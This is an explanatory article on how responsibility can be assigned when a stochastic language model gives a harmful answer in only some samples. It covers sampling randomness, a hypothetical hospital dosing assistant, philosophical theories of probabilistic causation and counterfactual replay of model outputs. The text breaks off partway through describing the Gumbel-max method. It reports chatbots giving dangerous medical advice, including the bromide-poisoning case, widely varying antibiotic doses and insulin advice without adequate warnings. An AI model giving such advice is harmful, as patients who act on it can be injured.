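# When does a stochastic model cause a harm that appears in only some of its samples?

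## How a model can answer the same question differently, and what counts as a cause

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are stochastic, meaning they draw their output at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The differences are mostly harmless, but occasionally one answer contains something dangerous that the others lack. If a person acts on it and an injury results, somebody has to work out whether the model, the company that built it or the person who used it was the cause. Long before these models existed, lawyers and philosophers debated causes that do harm only some of the time, such as drugs and asbestos. Applying their ideas to a model requires knowing where its randomness comes from.

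### From a prompt to an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes two components, a neural network and a sampler. The network takes the prompt and any text produced so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler then picks one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the sampler picks a special token that marks the end. The complete output is called a sample. A sample of 300 tokens contains 300 random draws, and each draw changes the text on which all later probabilities depend.

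The main control over the draw is temperature. If the network gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the token's probability at temperature $\tau$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A high temperature $\tau$ flattens the distribution, and as $\tau$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring token. For example, a model about to write the number in a dosing instruction might have only two candidates, the right dose, with probability 0.997 at temperature 1, and a dose ten times too large, with probability 0.003. With the same network and prompt, the probability of the wrong dose drops to about 9 in a million at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 2% at temperature 1.5.

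Many providers also exclude the least likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to the point where their combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the wrong dose in this toy case could never come up. In real answers, though, a dangerous dose can follow from an earlier error that was itself quite likely, such as a wrong unit or a wrong assumption about body weight, and a cutoff on rare tokens doesn't prevent that.

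The random draws come from a number generator whose starting number is called the seed. The same seed, settings, prompt and arithmetic produce the same sample. Chat services normally use a new seed for each request, so two people who type the same sentence get different sequences of draws, which is usually why their answers differ.

Answers can vary even at temperature zero, where the sampler always takes the top token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, traces this mostly to server load. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the last digits, and that order depends on how many requests a server is processing together. When two tokens are almost tied for the top, a difference in the last digits can change which one the sampler takes. Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a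 large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers shared the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After he rewrote the computations so that the order of addition no longer depended on load, all 1,000 answers were identical.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls the two sources intentional randomness and implementation randomness. Their effects differ greatly in size. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 9% for the open model llama3.1-8b, whereas at temperature 0.7 almost every run produced a new text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that implementation randomness barely changes token probabilities near 0 or 1 and matters much more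 for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A wrong dose with probability 0.003 is in the range it barely affects. So for a rare harm, intentional randomness is usually the first thing to check, at least when the rarity lies in a single token. Users cannot always adjust it, though. According to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let them set the temperature.

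Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, studied whether models refuse harmful requests or comply with them, a difference that matters more for harm than a change in wording. Larsen put 876 such requests to four small open models, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and had another language model label every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing only the seed changed the label on 5.1% of requests at temperature zero and on 23.6% at temperature 1. Part of the 5.1% is probably labelling noise. The models are far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, so the percentages may not apply to those.

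### A dangerous dose in 3 of 1,000 answers

Suppose a hospital gives patients a medical assistant built on a language model. The assistant answers a certain question about a drug with a dangerous dose in 3 of 1,000 samples. The developer could have released a more carefully trained version that does so in 1 of 1,000. A patient follows one of the dangerous answers and is injured. The two figures are harm rates, the share of samples that contain the harmful output. A harm rate holds only for stated prompts and settings, as the temperature arithmetic above shows.

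The rates are invented, but the situation is realistic. In *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026), six investigators typed the same three cases, about antibiotic doses for patients with kidney failure, into the free or institutional versions of six chatbots. Each investigator also gave one chatbot the same prompts three times, using a new browser session each time. Across those repeats, the recommended daily dose varied by an average of 50% for OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, and 469% for ChatGPT, relative to the lowest dose recommended. These were hard cases for which experts often give ranges, and a dose that departs from the literature doesn't necessarily harm the patient. But the repeats do show that one user can get materially different medical advice by asking the same question again.

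How likely is it that a harm this rare turns up at all? If each sample is harmful with probability $p$, it is harmless with probability $1-p$. For $n$ independent samples the chance that every one is harmless is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one harmful output is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The chance of at least one dangerous answer in 1,000 samples is about 95% with $p = 0.003$ and about 63% with $p = 0.001$. So if a thousand patients each ask the question once, at least one will probably receive a dangerous dose whichever version the hospital runs, although each patient's risk is only 0.3% or 0.1%. A clean test is also weak evidence of safety, because 1,000 trial runs would show no dangerous answer about 37% of the time with the careful version and about 5% of the time with the worse one.

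The formula holds only if each patient's answer is sampled independently. If the provider stored one answer and served it to all thousand patients, either all of them or none would get the dangerous dose.

### Causing a harm and answering for it

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls this by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in the English-speaking legal world. To apply it, a court asks whether the victim would still have been harmed without the defendant's act. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 decision on employment discrimination, the U.S. Supreme Court described the test as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", and added that events often have several but-for causes. The dangerous answer and the patient's decision to follow it can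 therefore both be but-for causes of the harm.

The test concerns singular causation, in which one particular event causes another, as when one answer causes one injury. General causation means that a kind of thing tends to cause a kind of harm, as smoking causes cancer. Philosophers also call these token and type causation (*The Metaphysics of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022). Courts that hear cases about toxic substances have long distinguished the two. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for American judges, explains that epidemiology addresses whether an agent can cause a disease, not whether it did so in a particular individual. Resampling, which means running a model again to see how often a result recurs, has the same limit. A thousand fresh runs of the medical assistant can show that it can give a dangerous dose, and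 roughly how often it does, but they don't include the answer the patient received.

But-for reasoning fails in some well-known cases. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on metaphysics, a terminally ill patient dies of an accidental morphine overdose. The disease would have killed her anyway, so her death did not depend on the overdose, yet nearly everyone judges that the overdose killed her. A similar problem arises when two fires merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have been enough, so neither was necessary, yet the courts hold whoever set either one liable. One family of theories does not require a cause to be necessary and treats causes as things that make an outcome more probable.

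The test also counts far too many things as causes. Oxygen in the air over England was probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, but nobody lists it among the causes. Courts require more than factual causation before they hold someone responsible for a harm. They also require proximate cause, which excludes coincidences and other links they regard as too remote. If a railway company negligently delays a train and a flood hits the train much further down the line, the damage would not have happened without the delay, but the company is not liable for it. Theorists disagree about whether proximate cause is a matter of fact or of policy. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose view is the subject of *Causation Outside the Law*, held that it often rests on fact, namely the everyday distinction between causes and "mere conditions". Responsibility usually also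 requires something else, such as a fault or a defective product. The developer's model may well have caused the patient's injury without the developer having done anything wrong.

### Three things that can be unknown

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he had bought online after consulting ChatGPT. His blood bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3.

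One question is whether a harmful output occurred. In the bromide case, the doctors had no access to the chat log. The patient said ChatGPT had stated that bromide can replace chloride, but the doctors thought the statement probably concerned other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 a question of their own, the reply included bromide with no specific health warning. This shows that the model could produce such an answer, but not what answer the patient read.

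It may also be unclear which version of a model gave the answer. The doctors inferred from the dates that the patient had used either version 3.5 or version 4.0. The same uncertainty would arise in the hospital example if the developer had both versions of the assistant in service at once. If each version had answered the same number of patients, three in four dangerous answers would come from the less careful one. If the more careful version had answered three times as many patients as the other, each would produce half of the dangerous answers.

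A complete log with a version number would close both of these gaps, but it would not show whether the harm would have happened without the alleged fault. The man with bromism had already decided to cut chloride out of his diet and might have found bromide some other way. In an old legal example, a crewman falls from a tug with no life preserver on board and drowns, and it is unclear whether anyone would have thrown one in time and far enough. A stochastic model makes the question harder because its answers depend on a random draw. Careful training would have removed two dangerous answers in every thousand on average, but whether this patient's answer was one of them depends on how the draw would have gone in the imagined run. An assumption about that draw has to be stated before anyone can replay the run with a different model.

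None of this settles who should be held responsible. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that when a reporter asked OpenAI about the case, the company pointed to its terms of use, which tell customers not to rely on its output as a sole source. Such terms are relevant to responsibility but not to any of the three gaps.

### One comparison for each candidate

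The question "Did the AI cause the injury?" has no single answer, because imagining a cause removed means imagining something else in its place, and the but-for test does not specify what. In the case of the hospital's patient, there are at least five possible replacements.

| Candidate cause | What to put in its place | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Whatever the patient would have used instead: a pharmacist, the package leaflet, another chatbot | The patient and the illness |
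| The training decision | The more carefully trained version | Prompt, settings, the hospital's checks |
| The deployment | The same model at a lower temperature, or with a pharmacist reviewing each dose | The trained model and the prompt |
| The prompt | The same question with the patient's weight or kidney function added | Model and settings |
| The random draw | Another draw from the same distribution | Everything else |

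Results for one row do not carry over to another. Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, varied both the model and the prompt. They wrote questions from imaginary parents of diabetic children with high blood sugar, and counted how often a model advised an immediate insulin dose without an adequate warning about insulin still active in the child's body. On the basic prompts, the rate ranged from 34% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's chat interface. When the prompt mentioned a recent meal or insulin dose, this failure became very rare in all four models that received the longer prompts. The choice of model and the missing mention of a meal or dose can both reasonably be called causes, but someone who varied only one of them would miss the other.

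The comparison in the training row can mislead, as an old railway case shows. A speeding train was hit by a falling tree. The tree would have missed if the train had not been speeding, but it would also have missed if the train had gone even faster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to argue for testing the faulty aspect of an act, here the excess speed, instead of the whole act. Retraining a model is like changing the train's speed. Almost any change to the network, careful or careless, could have given this patient a different answer, so a harmless answer from the carefully trained model would not by itself show that the carelessness caused the harm.

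The random draw passes the but-for test more easily than anything else in the table, because a fresh draw would have given the patient a safe dose 997 times in 1,000. Nobody is at fault for the result of a draw, but people did choose the temperature and decide to send the answers to patients unchecked. Those choices belong in the deployment row.

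## The sliced golf shot and the theory that causes raise probabilities

When an outcome depends on a random draw, often nobody can say for certain what would have happened without the alleged cause. One response is to weaken the but-for test and require only that a cause make its effect more probable. The philosopher Deborah Rosen devised a counterexample. A golfer slices her drive well to the right of the hole, which makes a hole-in-one even less likely than usual, but the ball happens to hit a tree trunk at the right angle and bounces into the cup. Hitchcock (2004), in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, calls this perhaps the most famous case of a cause that lowers the probability of its effect.

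### Suppes and the raised probability

Suppes (1984), in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, restated a theory that he had first published in 1970. An event $B$ is a prima facie cause of a later event $A$ if

$$P(A \mid B) > P(A)$$

In other words, $A$ is more probable given $B$ than it is overall. Suppes illustrates this with a study of cholera inoculation in 818 people. About 92% of them escaped the disease, compared with 99% of the 279 who were inoculated. Inoculation is therefore a prima facie cause of escaping cholera.

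An event can make another more probable without causing it, which is why Suppes adds "prima facie". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), a falling barometer makes a storm more probable, but low air pressure causes both. Suppes calls such a cause spurious, because once we know that the pressure has dropped, the barometer reading doesn't change the probability of a storm.

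Hidden factors can even reverse a comparison. Suppose a hospital sends its hardest dosing questions to the more careful version of its assistant. That version may then give a larger share of dangerous answers overall, even if it does better on every question. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. To avoid this problem, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright required that a cause raise the probability of its effect in every set of background conditions. Developers can check this more easily than epidemiologists can, because they can give both versions identical prompts. In *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, Weinberger argues that philosophers stressed probability-raising because they lacked an adequate theory of these hidden factors.

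None of this helps with the golfer, because a hole-in-one is less probable given a slice than it is overall, so on Suppes's definition the slice is not even a prima facie cause. Rosen's *In Defense of a Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1978) nevertheless defends Suppes's theory against another critic. The philosopher Ellery Eells tried to save the idea that causes raise probabilities by tracking how the probability of the effect changes over time. As the ball leaves the club, it is heading for a well-placed tree, so its chance of going in is higher than it was before the swing. On Eells's account, the ball therefore goes in because of the slice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that describes this account questions whether those are the most natural probabilities to assign.

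### Lewis and the chain of steps

In *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), David Lewis supposes that $c$ and $e$ both occur, and that just after $c$ the chance of $e$ is $x$. He says $e$ depends causally on $c$ if, without $c$, the chance of $e$ would have been much less than $x$. By "much less" he means less by a large factor, so a drop from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as a drop from 100% to 10%. Someone who connects a bomb to a random device with a very low chance of setting it off still causes the explosion if the bomb goes off. By the same reasoning, a developer can cause a harm by releasing a model even if the harm rate is only 3 in 1,000.

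Lewis counts one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependent steps leads from the first to the second, even if the first did not raise the probability of the second. He imagines two systems that can produce the same effect, a reliable one that is running and an unreliable one that is off. Someone throws a switch that turns the reliable system off and the unreliable one on, and by luck the unreliable one works. Throwing the switch made the effect less probable, but it made the steps inside the unreliable system more probable. The effect depended on those steps because the reliable system was off by the time they happened. Lewis concludes that throwing the switch caused the effect.

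The golf shot has the same structure. The slice made the ball much more likely to hit the trunk, and once the ball was heading right, it had almost no chance of going in unless it hit the trunk. So Lewis's account gives the answer most people would give about the golfer. Its weakness is that "much less" is vague. The drops he lists are all tenfold, and it is unclear whether a threefold drop, the difference between the two versions of the hospital's assistant, would be enough.

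### Hitchcock's question: rather than what?

A golfer who doesn't slice the ball might hit it squarely, hook it or not swing at all. The slice made a hole-in-one more probable than not swinging would have, but less probable than a square hit would have. Hitchcock argues that neither comparison is objectively the correct one, and that a causal claim is true or false only relative to a specific alternative. The ball went in because she sliced it rather than not swinging, but despite her slicing it rather than hitting it squarely.

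This may explain why people disagree about such cases. In a variant of the story, a squirrel kicks the ball away from the cup, and the ball bounces off a branch and goes in. The philosopher Helen Beebee, quoted in Futility Closet (2022), reports that some philosophers think the kick caused the hole-in-one, some think the ball went in despite the kick, and some accept both. If Hitchcock is right, those who accept both need not be contradicting themselves.

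Hitchcock's approach is less successful with events that raise the probability of an effect without causing it. Two gunmen shoot at a vase, each with a 50% chance of hitting it, and only one hits. The shot that missed had raised the probability of the vase shattering from 50% to 75%, but it didn't shatter the vase. Naming an alternative doesn't solve this, because the shot did raise the probability compared with not shooting. Hitchcock considers several replies and finds none wholly persuasive.

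### Fenton-Glynn and the completed path

Only one of the two bullets reached the vase. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, turns this kind of difference into a formal condition. He starts from a definition in Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, which first appeared in 2001. They represent a situation as a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. To test an alleged cause, they fix some of the other variables, such as those of a rival process, and check whether the effect then depends on the alleged cause. Halpern and Pearl wrote their definition for situations without chance. Fenton-Glynn instead checks whether the alleged cause raises the probability of the effect.

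His main example involves pre-emption, in which one process cuts off another that could have produced the same effect. Two mafia bosses, Corleone and Barzini, each order a gunman to kill a police chief. Corleone's man, Sonny, arrives first. He shoots with probability 0.9, and if he shoots, he kills with probability 0.5. Barzini's man, Turk, gets an opportunity only if Sonny doesn't shoot. Turk then shoots with probability 0.9 and, if he shoots, kills with probability 0.9. The chance of the chief's death, given Corleone's order, is

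$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.531$$

Without Corleone's order, the probability of the chief's death would have been $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, because the better marksman would have had his turn. Sonny shoots and kills the chief, so Corleone's order caused the death even though it lowered the probability from 0.81 to 0.531. Barzini's order raised the probability from 0.45 to 0.531 but did not cause the death.

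To get these verdicts, Fenton-Glynn requires that the alleged cause $x$ and the effect $E$ both occurred, and that for some alternative $x'$ and some setting $w$ of the variables off the path,

$$P(E \mid do(x, w)) > P(E \mid do(x', w))$$

Here $do$ means setting the variables from outside without altering anything earlier. The inequality must also hold when one adds, on the left side only, the actual values of any variables on the path from cause to effect. A further condition removes irrelevant parts from a compound cause. If one holds fixed that Turk does not shoot, the chance of death is about 0.45 with Corleone's order and about zero without it. Adding the fact that Sonny shot raises the 0.45 to 0.5. Barzini's order raises the chance of death only if one supposes that Sonny did not shoot. Adding the fact that Turk did not shoot then brings the chance back to about zero, so Barzini's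 order is not a cause.

A chancy process can also stop without anything interrupting it, which Fenton-Glynn calls fizzling, a term from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer. Suppose both gunmen happen not to shoot and the chief dies of an unrelated heart attack. If we hold fixed that the rival gunman does not shoot, each order raised the probability of the chief's death, but neither caused it. The definition gives this result because Sonny's failure to shoot cancels the increase from Corleone's order. It also rules out the bullet that missed the vase as a cause and counts the golfer's slice as one. If we hold fixed that the ball does not reach the cup directly, the slice raises its chance of going in, and hitting the tree raises it further.

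A drawback is that the verdict depends on which variables the model includes. A model with no variables between the order and the death cannot be used to distinguish a process that finished from one that stopped partway. Theorists are also still revising the underlying definition. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses a later version by Halpern, which holds other variables fixed only at their actual values, and cites a 2025 extension by Beckers to models that include chance.

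### Safety training that leaves some harm behind

Safety training can put a developer in the golfer's position, because a harm may still happen after training has made it less likely. Suppose the hospital's assistant is asked about a dose for a child. Before safety training, the model gave a dangerous dose in 50 of 1,000 samples, always by quoting the adult dose. The training taught it to calculate the dose from body weight, which removed nearly all of these errors but introduced a new one, a misplaced decimal point. The table gives invented harm rates for four versions that the developer could have released.

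| Version | Adult dose, per 1,000 samples | Misplaced decimal, per 1,000 samples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Released version | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| More careful training | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Training to refuse dose questions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the release satisfies Suppes's inequality depends on what else the developer might have done, because $P(A)$ is an average over all the developer's options, including the release. If the untrained, released and more careful versions were equally likely, the average harm rate would be 18 in 1,000, so releasing the actual version, with a rate of 3 in 1,000, would lower the probability of harm. If the developer was choosing only between the released and more careful versions, with equal probability, the average would be 2 in 1,000, and the same release would raise the probability of harm.

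Hitchcock's approach states what each cause is being compared with. The patient received a dangerous dose because the developer trained the model this way rather than more carefully, but despite the developer training it rather than leaving it untrained. Fenton-Glynn makes the same point about a doctor who can give no medicine, one dose or two, with a 10%, 90% or 50% chance of recovery respectively. If the doctor gives two doses and the patient recovers, the patient recovered because the doctor gave two doses rather than none, and despite the doctor giving two rather than one.

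The relevant comparison depends on why someone is asking. Someone deciding whether safety training is worth doing would naturally compare the model with a version that had no safety training. Someone who accuses the developer of carelessness needs to compare it with a version that was trained more carefully, since the complaint is that the developer did too little. Every other version looks bad next to one that refuses dose questions, but refusing has a drawback too, because the patient may then guess the dose.

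The totals also don't show how this particular answer went wrong. In Sober and Papineau's *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, Elliott Sober compares the squirrel's kick with a defoliant sprayed on a healthy plant, which survives. Both made the eventual outcome less probable. But the kick put the ball in the cup, while nobody would say that the spray caused the plant to survive. Sober takes the two cases to suggest that probabilities alone cannot define singular causation.

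Safety training can resemble either the kick or the defoliant. If the log shows a misplaced decimal point, the training is like the kick. On Lewis's account, it was a cause of the harm because it led to the faulty calculation, which led to the dangerous dose. This is so even though the training prevents 47 dangerous answers in every 1,000 on average. The training is also a cause under Fenton-Glynn's definition, because if we hold fixed that the model does not quote the adult dose, the training raises the harm rate from zero to about 2 in 1,000. If the log shows the adult dose, the training is like the defoliant. It had cut the rate of that error from 50 to 1 in 1,000, and the harm happened despite it.

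Lewis's chains can yield too many causes in this setting. Training changes computations throughout the network, so every answer depends on some computation that would not have happened in quite that form without the training. Unless we limit which events can be steps in a chain, the training counts as a cause of every harmful answer the model gives, including the kind it made fifty times rarer.

The charge of carelessness also depends on how the answer went wrong. The released version's harm rate is three times that of the more careful one, but both versions give the adult dose equally often. If this patient received the adult dose, choosing one version over the other did not change the probability of that error. In a parallel case from Hitchcock, Barney smokes, spends a lot of time in the sun and develops skin cancer. Smoking raised the probability that he would get some form of cancer,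 but it did not cause the cancer he got. An investigator who knows only that the dose was dangerous has to compare the total harm rates, but one who has the log can compare the rates for the error that occurred.

### Evidence of a cause, or the cause itself?

Some philosophers object that raising a probability is only evidence that one event caused another. Lewis illustrates the objection with an effect whose chance was 88% with the alleged cause and would have been 3% without it. The objector says that the effect most likely would not have happened without the alleged cause, but that there is a 3% chance it would have happened anyway, in which case the alleged cause was not a cause. *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall* quotes Eells, who held that very little about a particular case follows from general causal claims.

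Lewis replies that the objector assumes a hidden fact about what would have happened. If the chance is genuine, the laws of nature and the whole past leave the outcome open, so there is no such fact. Paul Humphreys took a similar view of a mouse that develops a tumour after exposure to two carcinogens. He held that both chemicals contribute to the chance of a tumour and that after this, in words Hitchcock quotes, "nothing else causal happens".

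Hitchcock thinks only some cases fit this picture. In one that does, two people each push a light source a little, and together the pushes give a photon a 75% chance of passing through a filter. The photon passes, and it would be wrongheaded to ask which push was really responsible. The question does make sense for the gunmen, since one bullet hit and the other missed. A language model's answer can resemble either case. Careless training and a high temperature are like the two pushes if both raise the probability of the wrong digit in a single draw. But if the training leads to a wrong unit early in the answer and the temperature leads to a wrong digit later, the text may show which error made the dose dangerous.

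Other philosophers accept that the link is evidential and try to say how strong the evidence is. Suppes concedes that no inference from general statistics to an individual case is logically valid, but he sees no reason to avoid such inferences, which people make whenever they estimate how long someone will live. Sober proposes that support for a singular causal claim grows with the average difference the cause makes to the probability of the effect. He prefers differences to ratios. Rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and from 0.001 to 0.003 are both threefold, but Sober regards a cause that produces the first as stronger.

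The smaller pair happens to match the harm rates of the two versions of the assistant. Sober's measure, which runs up to 1, would give the claim that careless training caused the injury a support of 0.002. That seems too low for a harm that has already occurred, given that the careless version produces three times as many such harms as the careful one. The measure works better for ranking rival causes of the same harm, where differences and ratios give the same order. Sober also recommends using everything known about the case, which for a model would include the exact prompt, the settings and any text it had written before the error.

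Lewis grants that the objection is "well taken" if the chance is counterfeit, meaning that details too small for anyone to discover in advance had already settled the outcome. A sampler's randomness is usually of this kind, because the seed, the network, the prompt and the arithmetic together fix the answer. The objector is therefore right about most deployed models, and a raised harm rate is evidence about the particular injury. But a provider can record the seed, unlike the minute details Lewis had in mind. An investigator with the seed can ask what the more careful version would have written with the same random numbers, although the result depends on the coupling, which is the assumption about how the draws in the two runs correspond.

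## One harmful answer replayed with the same or with fresh random numbers

A patient has received a dangerous dose from the less careful version of the hospital's assistant. Would the more careful version have given this patient one too? Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, open with a similar question about a patient who dies in hospital, and point out that nobody can go back in time to answer it. With a language model, an investigator can do a little better by giving the other version the same prompt. But that answer is also random, so the investigator has to decide whether to reuse the original random numbers or draw new ones.

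### The probability of necessity

The probability of necessity is the probability that a harm which did occur would not have occurred without the alleged cause. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every patient takes the dose in the answer, that every dangerous dose causes an injury, and that each answer is a single yes-or-no draw. Let $p_1 = 0.003$ be the harm rate for the less careful version, which has the alleged fault, and $p_0 = 0.001$ the rate for the more careful version, which does not.

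These two rates do not fix the probability of necessity (PN). It also depends on $q$, the share of draws on which both versions would give a dangerous dose:

$$PN = \frac{p_1 - q}{p_1}$$

The overlap $q$ cannot exceed the smaller of the two rates. It also cannot be negative, or smaller than $p_1 + p_0 - 1$, because two sets of draws that add up to more than 100% must overlap. Putting these limits into the formula gives

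$$\max\left(0, \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}\right) \le PN \le \min\left(1, \frac{1-p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published bounds of this kind in 2000. They hold when the alleged cause is independent of the noise, which here means that a patient's random numbers were unrelated to which version answered. For the hospital, the bounds are two-thirds and 1, and each coupling gives one value in that range.

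One coupling gives both versions the same random number, through a simple mechanism that Oberst and Sontag describe. It draws a number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and the harm occurs if $U$ is no greater than the version's harm rate. The less careful version then gives a dangerous dose when $U$ is at most 0.003, and the more careful one when $U$ is at most 0.001. Since this patient did get a dangerous dose, $U$ was at most 0.003, and was equally likely to be anywhere in that range. In a third of the range, the more careful version would have given a dangerous dose too. The probability of necessity is therefore 2/3, the lowest value the bounds allow.

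In the other obvious coupling, the more careful version draws a fresh random number. Its chance of giving a dangerous dose is then 0.1% whatever happened in the actual run, so the probability of necessity is $1 - p_0$, or 99.9%.

The next table shows what each coupling implies for a million patients. It includes a third, artificial coupling in which no random number is dangerous for both versions.

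| How the draws correspond | Dangerous dose from both versions | Only from the less careful | Only from the more careful | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number for both | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 67% |
| Fresh number for each | 3 | 2,997 | 997 | 99.9% |
| No number dangerous for both | 0 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

In the hospital's case, the fault was probably necessary for the harm under any of the three. That changes when the two versions are almost equally safe. Suppose the harm rates are 1.01 and 1 per 1,000. With the same number, the probability of necessity is $0.01/1.01$, or about 1%. With a fresh number it is still 99.9%. The bounds now run from 1% to 100%, so a developer whose carelessness made almost no difference to anyone's risk either almost certainly did not cause this injury or almost certainly did, depending on an assumption about random numbers. (The same-number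 figure passes one half exactly when the fault more than doubles the harm rate, a threshold that matters in litigation over drugs and asbestos.)

In the earlier example of safety training, two in three of the dangerous answers had misplaced decimal points, which more careful training would have removed. The others gave the adult dose, which it would not have removed. Suppose the same random draws lead to the adult dose in both versions of the model. Then a patient whose answer had a misplaced decimal point would have been safe with the more careful version, and a patient who got the adult dose would not. The two-thirds figure is an average over these two kinds of patient, and a log of the conversation can make it more precise by showing which kind a particular patient was.

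### Why more runs do not help

Running each version a billion times would estimate $p_1$ and $p_0$ almost exactly, but it would not distinguish between the rows of the table, because every row has the same two rates, 3,000 and 1,000 dangerous doses per million. The rows differ only in how answers from one version are paired with answers from the other, and an ordinary run produces a single answer from one version. The investigator can create pairs by giving both versions related random numbers, but this requires choosing a coupling first, and the pairs will reflect that choice.

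Oberst and Sontag prove the point with a draw among four outcomes. A common way to sample is to lay the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, give each a length equal to its probability, and pick the one where a random number falls. Reordering the outcomes leaves their probabilities unchanged, but in this example it changes the result of the imagined run from the third outcome to the fourth.

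The order of the answers on the line can also change the probability of necessity for the dangerous dose. Suppose the less careful version gives a dangerous dose with probability 0.003 and two harmless answers, A and B, with probabilities 0.500 and 0.497. The more careful version gives them with probabilities 0.001, 0.510 and 0.489. If the dangerous dose comes first on the line, it takes up 0 to 0.003 in the less careful version and 0 to 0.001 in the more careful one, so the probability of necessity is 2/3. If it comes between A and B, it takes up 0.500 to 0.503 in the less careful version and 0.510 to 0.511 in the more careful one. These ranges don't overlap, so the probability of necessity is 1.

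Sampling can't settle whether careless training caused the injury, and the source code doesn't seem to settle it either. If the hospital's server logged its random numbers, there is a definite answer to what the more careful version would have written on that server with those numbers. But that answer can depend on the order of the vocabulary, which is an engineering detail. A provider could reorder the vocabulary without changing any patient's risk, and it would be odd if that changed whether careless training had caused an injury.

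### Reasons for each coupling

The but-for test changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, which favours reusing the random numbers. The developer's training decision had no effect on the seed, so the seed should be held fixed. Using a fresh draw changes both the training and the random numbers, and attributes the effect of the new numbers to the training. Comparing the less careful version with itself gives a probability of necessity of zero if the numbers are reused, as it should when nothing has changed, but 99.7% if they are fresh. With fresh numbers, even a version ten times as dangerous, with a harm rate of 3%, would have left this patient unharmed 97% of the time.

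Fresh draws also make the number of valid individual complaints exceed the number of extra injuries. In the table, the less careful version causes 2,000 extra injuries per million patients under every coupling. Under fresh draws, though, 2,997 injured patients can each truthfully say that the more careful version would have spared them. The difference is the 997 people whom the more careful version would have injured and the less careful one did not. They have no reason to sue and cannot know that they belong to this group.

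Fresh draws may be closer to what would really have happened. If the developer had trained the model for another month, nothing would have made the server use the same seed when this patient pressed Enter. Lewis's view that a genuine chance leaves no hidden fact about how the draw would have come out also favours fresh numbers, but it applies fully only to a sampler that takes its numbers from a physical source of chance. For such a sampler, we could say only that the imagined run had a risk of 0.1%.

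The realistic answer makes too many other things into causes. If a patient paused to sneeze before sending the question and so got a different seed, the sneeze was a but-for cause of the injury with a probability of 99.7%. Fresh draws therefore need a second requirement to exclude the sneeze, such as that a cause must raise the probability of the harm. The same-number coupling doesn't need one, because under it, in a yes-or-no draw, anything that leaves the harm rate unchanged has zero probability of being a but-for cause.

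The same-number coupling therefore seems the better choice for deciding whether the fault did the harm. Whatever one's view of chance, it also has the advantage of giving the lower bound on the probability of necessity, which holds however the draws correspond. The hospital's patient can claim a probability of at least two-thirds without defending any coupling. A patient of the developer with rates of 1.01 and 1 per 1,000 can claim only 1%, and any higher figure depends on an assumption that no experiment can support.

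### The Gumbel-max method

A real answer takes hundreds of random draws, each from tens of thousands of tokens. In 2024 two groups independently found a way to replay such an answer. Chatzi and colleagues replayed answers after changing some of the text, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, replayed them after changing the model. Both groups built on Oberst and Sontag's method, which has four steps.

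1. **Write the sampler as a fixed function.** At position $i$, each token $t$ in the vocabulary has a probability $p_{i,t}$ from the network. Give each token its own random number $u_{i,t}$, add it to the logarithm of the probability, and choose the token with the highest total:

$$t_i = \arg\max_t \left(\log p_{i,t} + u_{i,t}\right)$$

2. **Recover the noise.** Find the values of $u$ that produced the original answer.
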